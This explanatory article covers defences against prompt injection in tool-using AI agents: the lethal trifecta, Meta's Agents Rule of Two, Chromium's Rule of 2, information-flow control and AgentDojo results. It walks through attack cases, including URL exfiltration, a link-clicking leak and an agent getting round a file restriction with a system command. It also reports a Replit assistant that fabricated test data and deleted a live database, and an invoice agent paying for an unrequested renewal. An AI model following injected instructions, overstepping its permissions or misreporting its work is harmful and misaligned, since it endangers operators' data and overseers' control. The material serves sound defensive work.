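# Prohibited Capability Combinations for AI Agents

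## What an agent can do, and how an attacker can use it

A prohibited capability combination is a set of capabilities that a rule bars any one AI agent from holding at the same time, even if the rule permits each alone. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as answering a customer or fixing a bug in a program. Its capabilities are whatever it can do or reach through its tools, credentials and network connection, regardless of its instructions. For example, an agent instructed only to read files has the capability to delete them if its login permits deletion.

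*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal case in which one tool reads files and another sends web requests. Each tool passes its own security check, yet an agent with both can read an internal document and post its contents to a server outside the company. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint guide to adopting AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

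### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through, and all agents share its core. A program around the model, usually called a harness, combines the operator's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model replies with more tokens. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

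The harness and the tools, not the model, access files and servers, using whatever credentials the operator has given them. Ordinary software outside the model can therefore limit what happens, but it can also fail to. Codex's sandbox (a restricted environment) covers its own command-line tool but not tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Those added tools have to enforce their own limits.

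A tool's output goes at the end of the agent's prompt. Bolin explains that after a tool call, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a file the agent has just read becomes part of the same sequence of text as the operator's instructions. Items in the prompt have role labels (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicate how much weight their content should have, but these labels do not stop a sentence in a file from working as a command.

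Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such guarantee, because they receive data and instructions in the same stream of tokens and only predict the next one.

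### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. Without needing an account on the recruiter's system, a candidate adds hidden text to a CV ordering the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

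A CV of this sort is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that reaches the model and could have been written by someone the operator does not trust. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists code files, comments, descriptions of proposed changes and the output of external tools as entry points. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker would rather it did not. Developers who make that mistake tend to ignore prompt injection because they see it as an embarrassment for the model vendor, although their own users could lose data.

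Developers partly defend against these attacks by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data, marking off untrusted passages, and running detectors over incoming text. David C expects these defences to make attacks less likely but not to eliminate them. Willison is more critical of detectors whose vendors claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security and an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Neither proves that a complete fix is impossible, and David C says only that one may never come. But the case for restricting capabilities depends only on nobody having a complete fix now. In its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, OpenAI still tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted.

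Security engineers have long called a program in such an agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to change. Because the compiler did have permission, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

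Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to keep them apart. He notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Letting users choose a file name and having a licence to write in one directory were each harmless alone, but became dangerous when one program had both.

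An agent that reads strangers' text while acting with its operator's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Hardy could fix the compiler by making it specify whose permission it was using for each file, but David C thinks a language model cannot be fixed this way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises planning for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, a test that can be applied to any agent.

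### A support agent in three steps

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent for customer support. At first the agent only reads tickets and drafts replies, and an employee checks each draft before sending it. Anyone can write a ticket, so the agent handles untrusted content. An attacker who hijacks it can corrupt a draft, for example by making it recommend a refund the shop doesn't owe. According to documentation from Findy, a Japanese company, an agent that reads untrusted text but can't write or use the network produces at worst a wrong answer. That is nearly true here, but if the agent handles several tickets in one session (one run with one context window, the text the model can take in at once), a hijacked draft could also include one customer's address in a reply to another, and the employee might not notice before sending it.

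The agent would write better drafts if it could look up orders, so the shop gives it a database credential, which is a secret such as a password, token or API key. A hurried engineer copies the one the shop's website uses, which can read and change every customer's record. An attacker can now write a ticket that instructs the agent to mark the attacker's order as refunded, redirect someone else's parcel or delete the order history. None of this requires sending a message outside the company. With a read-only credential, the attacker could do much less. The agent might still pull up other customers' records, but they would end up in a draft on an employee's screen, with no direct route to the attacker.

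The shop then lets the agent send web requests so that it can check couriers' tracking pages for customers. The attacker's ticket now tells the agent to look up customer records and load a web address that ends in those records. The request looks like an ordinary page visit to the network, and the attacker reads the records from the receiving server's log. Sending private data or secrets to someone not entitled to them is called exfiltration. The attacker can get the database password the same way if it is stored anywhere the agent can read. If the database also accepts outside connections, the attacker can then access it without the agent until the shop changes the password. Hostile instructions can now also reach the agent through the tracking pages, as well as through tickets.

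An external request is any action that sends information outside the operator's boundary. A web request is the most obvious example, but Willison also counts loading an image or offering a link for a user to click. In one of GitLab's worked examples, an attacker submits a change to a public software project with instructions hidden in the code. An agent assigned to review the change reads an access token from the machine it runs on and posts the token in a public review comment, where the attacker picks it up.

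### Permissions judged one at a time

The standard advice in computer security is least privilege, which means that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. An engineer who applied it to the support agent would check whether the job requires each permission, and reading tickets, looking up orders and checking couriers' websites would all pass. But access to the websites, which exposes nothing sensitive by itself, turned a contained problem into a leak of the customer database. The danger was the route from the database to the web, which a list of individual permissions doesn't show.

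Least privilege still helps. A read-only credential, limited to the customer whose ticket is open, would have made both later steps far less damaging. But the principle gives no reason to refuse a capability that the job needs. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The right level of access then depends on what the agent has read as well as on its job. A customer may see only their own orders, so an agent processing that customer's ticket could see no others.

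Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. Schneider and colleagues, citing this test, report that 302 of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (82.7%) required more than one tool. That share deserves some caution because Wu's program, ChainFuzzer, is designed to expose unsafe chains of tools, so it will mostly find flaws of that kind. The papers that cite the result also give different counts, since *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes all 365 as multi-tool flaws. Jiang and colleagues report that the flaws turned up in 19 of the 20 applications, which is more informative than the percentage.

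Schneider and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues built attacks from sequences of prompts, each rated below 2% for harmfulness by itself. The full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models, which suggests that checking each step separately could miss such attacks. OpenAI's guide tells companies to review each capability "alone and in combination", and warns that an agent with access to sensitive data and the ability to send data externally could disclose it.

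### The three pairings

Three pairings are the main candidates for an outright ban.

- Untrusted content with write access: an agent that reads what strangers have written should not be able to change files, records, code or settings. The harm to prevent is a stranger altering or destroying the operator's systems by way of the agent.
- Agents in build pipelines with production data: an agent that runs inside the automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases software (a CI agent, for continuous integration) should not reach the live records of a running service. The harm to prevent is a malicious code change, or a botched build, exposing or wrecking real customers' data.
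- Secrets with external requests: an agent that can read a password, token or key should not be able to send information outside the operator's boundary. The harm to prevent is the theft of a credential that the thief can go on using without the agent.

By its third step, the support agent has broken the bans on write access and on external requests. It also fits Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Both the trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two are related to these prohibited pairings.

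Only the ban on write access mentions untrusted content. The other two deliberately apply even to an agent that reads only text from trusted colleagues, because agents can also do damage without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues imagine an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The company had authorised every call, but the salaries still went to people who should not see them. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

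Those two cases are illustrations, but SC Media describes a real one, in which the coding assistant of the software company Replit ignored instructions, fabricated test data and deleted a live production database. It attributes the loss to broad permissions combined with unpredictable behaviour, not malice. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would not have helped in any of these cases, because no instructions were injected. Removing a capability would have helped in all of them, but it also blocks legitimate work, since an agent that cannot send email cannot deliver the summary.

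People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. Willison would forbid the combination, at least for users who assemble their own tools, because he doesn't trust any filter to make it safe. Jiang and colleagues would let the agent keep its tools but have software track where each piece of data came from and block it from reaching forbidden destinations. OpenAI's guide comes closest to allowing the combination under supervision, with independent approval needed before any action that is high-stakes or hard to undo.

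## The case for forbidding the combination

Software engineers banned combinations of properties before AI agents existed. According to Willison (2025), the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, added such a rule to their security documentation in *Chromium Docs* in 2019.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of browser code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Inputs are untrustworthy if they come from an unverified source, or if their format is complicated enough for code to misread, as with a PNG image. In unsafe languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program overwrite the wrong memory, and an attacker who finds the mistake may be able to take over the program. Highly privileged code can do anything the computer's user can do.

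Dropping any one of these properties limits the damage in a different way. If the code is in a memory-safe language such as Rust, an attacker can't use a malicious image to exploit a memory bug. If the code runs in a sandbox, an attacker who takes it over has little to steal. If the code accepts only data cryptographically verified as coming from a trusted company, it won't process the attacker's image. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code with all three properties, so programmers have to choose one to drop.

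The team had good evidence for worrying about memory corruption, which plainly caused all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs as of March 2019. The team admits that older code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the browser's networking process is written in C++, handles a lot of untrustworthy data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. The team gives priority to preventing new violations and reduces the old ones over time.

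A programmer can replace an unsafe language such as C++ with Rust, but an agent's designer cannot yet use a language model that is certain to ignore injected instructions. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. The model is in effect an unsafe language that the designer cannot replace, so the designer can only restrict what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can do.

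### From the lethal trifecta to the Agents Rule of Two

Willison described his lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and external communication) in June 2025. He lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, that researchers had tricked into leaking data. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor oversees the tools a user combines from different sources, so he tells those users to "avoid that lethal trifecta combination entirely". A single tool can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing data from those repositories.

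In later posts, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three legs, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. An agent without private data or outside content is much less useful, whereas many tasks don't require sending anything to strangers. For this reason, he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in June 2026. It limits the network requests ChatGPT can make, so a planted instruction may still distort an answer but has far fewer ways to send data out. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so an attacker can't get past it with persuasive text, as they could with a model acting as a guard.

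The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who makes a support agent delete a customer's order history has sent nothing anywhere, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta misses harms of this sort, some of them nastier than a leak. Meta's security researchers addressed this on 31 October 2025 with a rule that draws on both the trifecta and Chromium's rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent must satisfy no more than two of the following properties within a session:

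- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

In the diagram that accompanies the rule, Property B covers company secrets, source code and the settings of production systems as well as personal data. The rule applies to a single session, because a new session starts without any hostile text from the last one. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent may still do it, but not autonomously. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions or the operator needs "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as temporary, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

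This rule is looser than a ban on the three pairings. Meta permits an agent that reads secrets and makes external requests (properties B and C), as long as it reads nothing untrustworthy. Meta's diagram at first labelled every pair "safe". After readers objected, the team changed the label to "lower risk", and a co-author explained on Hacker News (in a thread reproduced by frontpage) that the rule is a "minimum bar", not sufficient security. Willison had objected in particular to pairing untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state, which he thinks can do harm without any private data.

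### Email-Bot

Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends the bot's user a spam email with hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The attack works only if the bot reads the spam (A), opens the private messages (B) and sends them to the attacker with its tool for new emails (C). Meta offers three designs, each of which blocks a different step.

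In the BC design, the bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. The user gives up summaries of mail from everyone else, which for many people is the mail most in need of sorting. The design is also hard to build. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary on Meta's post, says the "BIG problem" is that spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox and something has to tell them apart. A friend could also forward a hostile message or lose control of their account.

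The AC design removes the bot's access to private data, as in Meta's example of a bot in a test environment. If the bot obeys a spam message and sends an email, it has no private data to include. The protection is strong because it doesn't depend on judging whether a message is malicious, but a bot without access to the inbox can't do the job its user wanted.

With the AB design, the bot reads everything but can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The attack stops at an unsent draft. The user keeps most of the bot's value and loses some speed, so most people would probably choose this design. Its protection depends on how well the recipients are chosen or how carefully the person checks. Strictly speaking, the bot still has property C, since it can send email. mbgsec approves of this and points out that Meta restricts what the agent may pass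 to a tool, whereas Willison would block the third leg altogether. The Rule of Two therefore counts a narrowed capability as a missing one.

Meta applies the same reasoning to three other agents:

- A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private information (AB). A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant can open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it has put together itself.
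- A research browser fills in forms and visits arbitrary websites (AC). It runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts, and the operator limits how much private information it gets beyond the initial request.
- An internal coder writes and runs code on a company's production systems (BC). Software filters everything it reads by author, and people review cases where the filter has blocked something harmless.

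The coder looks the weakest. mbgsec doubts that filtering by author would work, because most commits (recorded changes to code) are unsigned, and it is easy to put someone else's name on an unsigned commit. An attacker who gets past the filter reaches an unsupervised agent with production access, which is the worst case the rule was meant to prevent.

### Switching properties within a session

An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. In Meta's example, it starts in the AC configuration, browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive. It then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate, and it cannot switch back. An agent that plans company travel could research hotels in the first configuration, then consult the staff calendar in the second to choose between them.

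The order matters because a context window keeps what enters it. Once the agent has read a hostile web page, the page's instructions stay in the context and can take effect many steps later, so property A lasts until the session ends. Private data also stays once the agent has read it, but the harness can withdraw the tools for sending it at any time. So the agent can safely browse first and read the calendar afterwards, provided it never goes back online. If it read the calendar first and then browsed, a hostile page could contain instructions to send the calendar's contents, and the agent would still have a way to send them.

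Meta omits the details of how to do this safely. Its example disables only communication, but property C also covers changes of state, so an agent that has read hostile text would also have to lose its write access to the internal systems. An agent might also have left something behind while it was online, such as a script that sends out any new file it finds, and removing the agent's network tool would not stop that script.

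### The attacker who keeps trying

Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of injections counts for little because an attacker will look for the 1% and find it. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI companies to imitate Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agrees with that as advice about unreliable materials but thinks it fails for security, because attackers, unlike flaws in iron, seek out the weakest point.

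If each email an attacker sends has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance passes 50% at 69 emails and 95% at about 300, which cost almost nothing to send.

Real models don't follow this formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Retrying helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some attacks fail however often they are repeated. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment,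 but in a graphical interface, even with safeguards on, attackers had a 57.1% chance of success by the 200th attempt.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

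The argument is harder to make for newer models, which resist prompt injection better. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* reported that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic's own documentation. Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent, and none of 720 attempts worked on three recent models with an automatic safety check on. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suggests an attack he thinks the check would miss, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent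 to run a second, malicious package before testing.

These are good results, but they don't show that the rate is zero. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds on average once in 240 tries would fail 720 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker can also target many people. If 10,000 people used an agent that failed 0.2% of the time, one email to each would yield about 20 successes, assuming the benchmark's rate held outside the benchmark. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can do, since twenty stolen company databases would do far more harm than twenty bad summaries.

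How much an attacker gains from persistence also depends on whether they can see the results. One commenter in the thread on frontpage contrasts a person's one-off request to a chatbot with an automated order-taker at a drive-through restaurant. Someone who plants text on a website for the chatbot to find has to guess what the person will ask and may never learn whether the text worked. Customers at the drive-through can try a phrase, listen to the response and come back with a better one. A vendor that monitors all its users can also block new attacks when it notices them, as OpenAI says it does. Willison likes this because it shortens the time an attack keeps working, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

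Removing a capability gives protection that doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled. If the harness has no tool for sending messages and the network blocks the machine's outgoing traffic, no wording of an incoming email can get a message out. Willison (2025) rejects the common objection that no security measure is perfect, citing parameterised queries. If a programmer applies them wrongly, fixing the mistake restores full protection against SQL injection. Nobody can fix the 1% of attacks that a filter misses in this way, because there is no particular mistake to correct.

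### What the argument depends on

The argument only works if the capability is really gone. Anthropic designed the web-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that a hostile page couldn't make Claude visit an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison recounts that a researcher named Ayush Paul made a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out its user's name by clicking through them. Each click sent a request to his server, which let him recover the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

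Private data can be just as hard to keep from an agent. Google's coding tool Antigravity refuses by default to open certain files, which often contain passwords, but the restriction did not cover every way of reading them. In an attack by the security firm PromptArmor, which Willison also posted about, the tool's agent ran into the restriction and then printed the file with an ordinary system command.

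An automated ban has the same weakness. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that removes forbidden combinations from an agent's permissions before it starts work. In the example policy, if an agent can read the database and also send external email or make web requests, the software removes the sending permission. This is meant to make the trifecta "structurally impossible", and it would for the permissions on the list. But a tool that sends data under another name would get through, and deciding which tools count is one of the harder parts of writing such a rule.

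The ban also has to cover the harm that people care about. Meta warns that its Rule of Two isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges or spam, or against less serious effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database without any attacker involved. It needed only access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state, a pair that the rule allows. Meta adds that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that companies should use the rule to supplement least privilege.

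### Agents that need all three

The most common complaint is that a useful agent needs all the capabilities the rule would separate. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action. He calls the resulting danger the "architectural cost of usefulness", and has seen trial projects fail because their agents could do too little. Untrustworthy input is also more common than it first appears, and may include a database that a company regards as its most reliable source. When Willison told a commenter on Hacker News that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, the commenter replied that this covers any customer database that has ever stored an email.

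Supporters of a ban can answer that the task needs all three properties, but no single session does. Email-Bot could use one session to read a stranger's message, with no access to the inbox and no way to send anything. A second session, with inbox access and the ability to send, could then write the reply without seeing the message.

If the first session writes a free-text summary for the second, it might copy the attacker's instructions into it, and the second session would then have all three properties again. Under Chromium's guidelines, developers can't use a model to sanitise data. Browser engineers handle a similar problem by having a sandboxed process convert a PNG image into a plain grid of pixels, and passing only the pixels to privileged code. Email-Bot's first session could likewise fill in a short form with a meeting date and a choice of "accept" or "decline". An attacker could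 still put a false date on the form, but couldn't fit a command into it. The second session can't respond to anything the form leaves out, however, so this approach suits scheduling much better than correspondence.

A new session also has to start without injected content from the old one. McKerchar points out that an injection confined to the context window ends with the session, but one that reaches an agent's permanent memory comes back every time the agent starts. Other agents that read the same memory can pick it up too. Meta's wording leaves some doubt about whether saving a note to memory counts as changing state. mbgsec guesses that it doesn't, but thinks it will need to as more agents keep notes between sessions.

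Some tasks cannot be divided, and for those the rule requires supervision. Meta concedes that this does not suit agents running in the background well, because asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. For now, it prefers conventional software limits and human approval, and it is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents.

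## The case for controlling the flow of data instead

Under Meta's rule, an email assistant that can read strangers' messages, search private ones and send replies needs supervision even to confirm a lunch date. Supporters of information-flow control would let the assistant keep all three capabilities. Before each action, software would check where the data used for it came from and who may see that data. The software would let the lunch confirmation go out at once but hold back a reply that passed one correspondent's secrets to another.

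These supporters are no more optimistic about language models than Willison is. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adopted the same worst-case assumption about a hijacked agent that David C recommends. The supporters are confident in controlling data flow because ordinary software runs the check, using labels that an attacker's text cannot change.

### Label, propagate, check

Information-flow control has three steps. First, software labels each piece of data that the agent takes in. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label gives a level, such as public or private, or a list of people who may read it. Next, the software propagates the labels by giving whatever the model writes a label calculated from the labels on everything the model has read. Finally, before each tool call, a program called a policy engine compares the labels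 with the rule for that tool and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The calculation follows one rule: a result is trusted only if all its sources are trusted, and only people who could read every source may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as a "join", ⊔, using the kind of ordering that Dorothy Denning proposed for computer security in 1976. Let T stand for trusted, U for untrusted, L for public ("low") and H for secret ("high"). Then:

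- T ⊔ U = U
- L ⊔ H = H
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, where each set lists a document's permitted readers

A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted, and a summary of two documents may go only to people allowed to read both. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used. Under this rule, a session's label can only get more restrictive as the agent reads more.

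Costa and colleagues at Microsoft protect agents with two policies. Under the trust policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or its arguments. Under the reader policy, it may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. With the reader policy alone, an injection in a hostile email could still make the agent send messages, but the recipients would learn nothing they weren't already entitled to read. The trust policy alone lets the agent share private data with new people as long as its context is trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted this.

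### The public issue and the sales figures

Microsoft applies these rules to the attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user named sofiagarcia files an issue in a public repository, asking for a comment containing information from contoso/core, a private repository. An agent handles the issue on behalf of alexmurphy_contoso, who can open both repositories. Without flow control, the agent reads the private repository and publishes its contents in the comment.

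With flow control, the agent's context starts with the label (trusted, public). The label becomes (untrusted, public) when the agent reads the issue, and (untrusted, private) when it opens contoso/core. A policy bars an agent in that state from posting anywhere public, so the comment fails however persuasive the issue is.

The same agent can do other work without interruption. It can answer public issues using public code, because a context labelled (untrusted, public) contains nothing to leak. It can also work across private repositories, where the context is (trusted, private) and the comments stay inside the company. The Agents Rule of Two would require supervision for both jobs, because it is based on what the agent can do rather than what it has read.

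Microsoft's other example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to Alex out of curiosity. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply would go out without a prompt.

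Whether a system catches this kind of honest mistake depends on who writes the policy. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its workplace chat service, lets any message through if the agent's context is trusted. It compares the channel's members with the permitted readers only if the context is untrusted. Applied to email, that policy would let Priya's figures reach Marco if the software counted both colleagues' emails as trusted.

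Labels can stop leaks that would get past filters that search outgoing messages for private data. When Ayush Paul got Claude to spell out its user's name by clicking on links, no single request contained anything private. Under the reader policy, every click would have inherited the private label of the context it came from, so the software would have blocked the first one. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can watch the sequence of an agent's actions may still infer a little about the data behind them. They leave this gap open because closing it would mean blocking nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

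### The dual-model pattern

Labelling alone would make many agents useless, because one stranger's email would mark the whole context as untrusted and block every consequential action after it. The usual remedy is to keep the email out of the main model's context. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, gives the example of an assistant asked to update a to-do list with action items from an email. A privileged model with tools plans the steps but never receives the email. A quarantined model without tools reads it and extracts the action items. Ordinary software stores them in a variable, and the privileged model passes the variable to the to-do list by name, without reading the contents.

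Hidden instructions in Julia's email could then put nonsense on the to-do list but couldn't make the assistant delete anything. The values in the variables are still a weak point. If the task were to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, an injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would pass it on without reading it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, addresses this with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first real progress after two and a half years of "alarmingly little". As TechSpot describes the design, a privileged model writes the plan as a program in a stripped-down version of Python, in which one line might fetch the latest email and store it in a variable.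 A quarantined model reads the email itself. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, so if the recipient's address came from untrusted content, it can block the message or ask the user. An attacker can't add steps, because the steps come from the user's request alone.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of having the model write a complete program. It hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the main model might receive an email's trusted timestamp while the body stays in a variable. Each argument of a tool call has its own label, so a policy can require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in its body.

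Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES handles it as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their contents in a variable.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and software forces the answer to be "true" or "false".
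3. The main model looks at that answer, which is the only thing it learns from the emails.
4. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable, still without reading it.

The answer in step 2 comes from untrusted text, so strictly speaking it makes the context untrusted. FIDES therefore also includes the data's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer while rejecting untrusted free text. This works like the short form that could connect Email-Bot's two sessions, so a stranger can still get a false meeting into the calendar.

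### How the systems do on AgentDojo

Most of the measurements come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and online banking) and 97 tasks for an agent to carry out in them, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. It also includes goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account, with the instructions hidden where a stranger could plausibly put them. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Afterwards, code inspects the inbox or the bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark doesn't use a language model for this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

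In 2024, the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. The benchmark has since grown, so results from different years aren't exactly comparable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, as an unweighted average of the four environments. It also gives the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with attacks, counted after the team reviewed them by hand.

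| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both had checks on. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of a basic agent without checks. Better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the basic agent by 16 points when both had checks on, and came within 6.3 points of it when both had them off.

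Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, but the 152 successes are less than a quarter of AgentDojo's original 629 cases, and they used a version with more attacks. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks on. The team reported zero after a review that discounted attacks the policy permitted, such as an injected Slack message without links or private data, and attacks that only altered some text. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules as written. The team had also labelled a field untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched exactly where attacks could appear, whereas a company labelling its own data has to guess.

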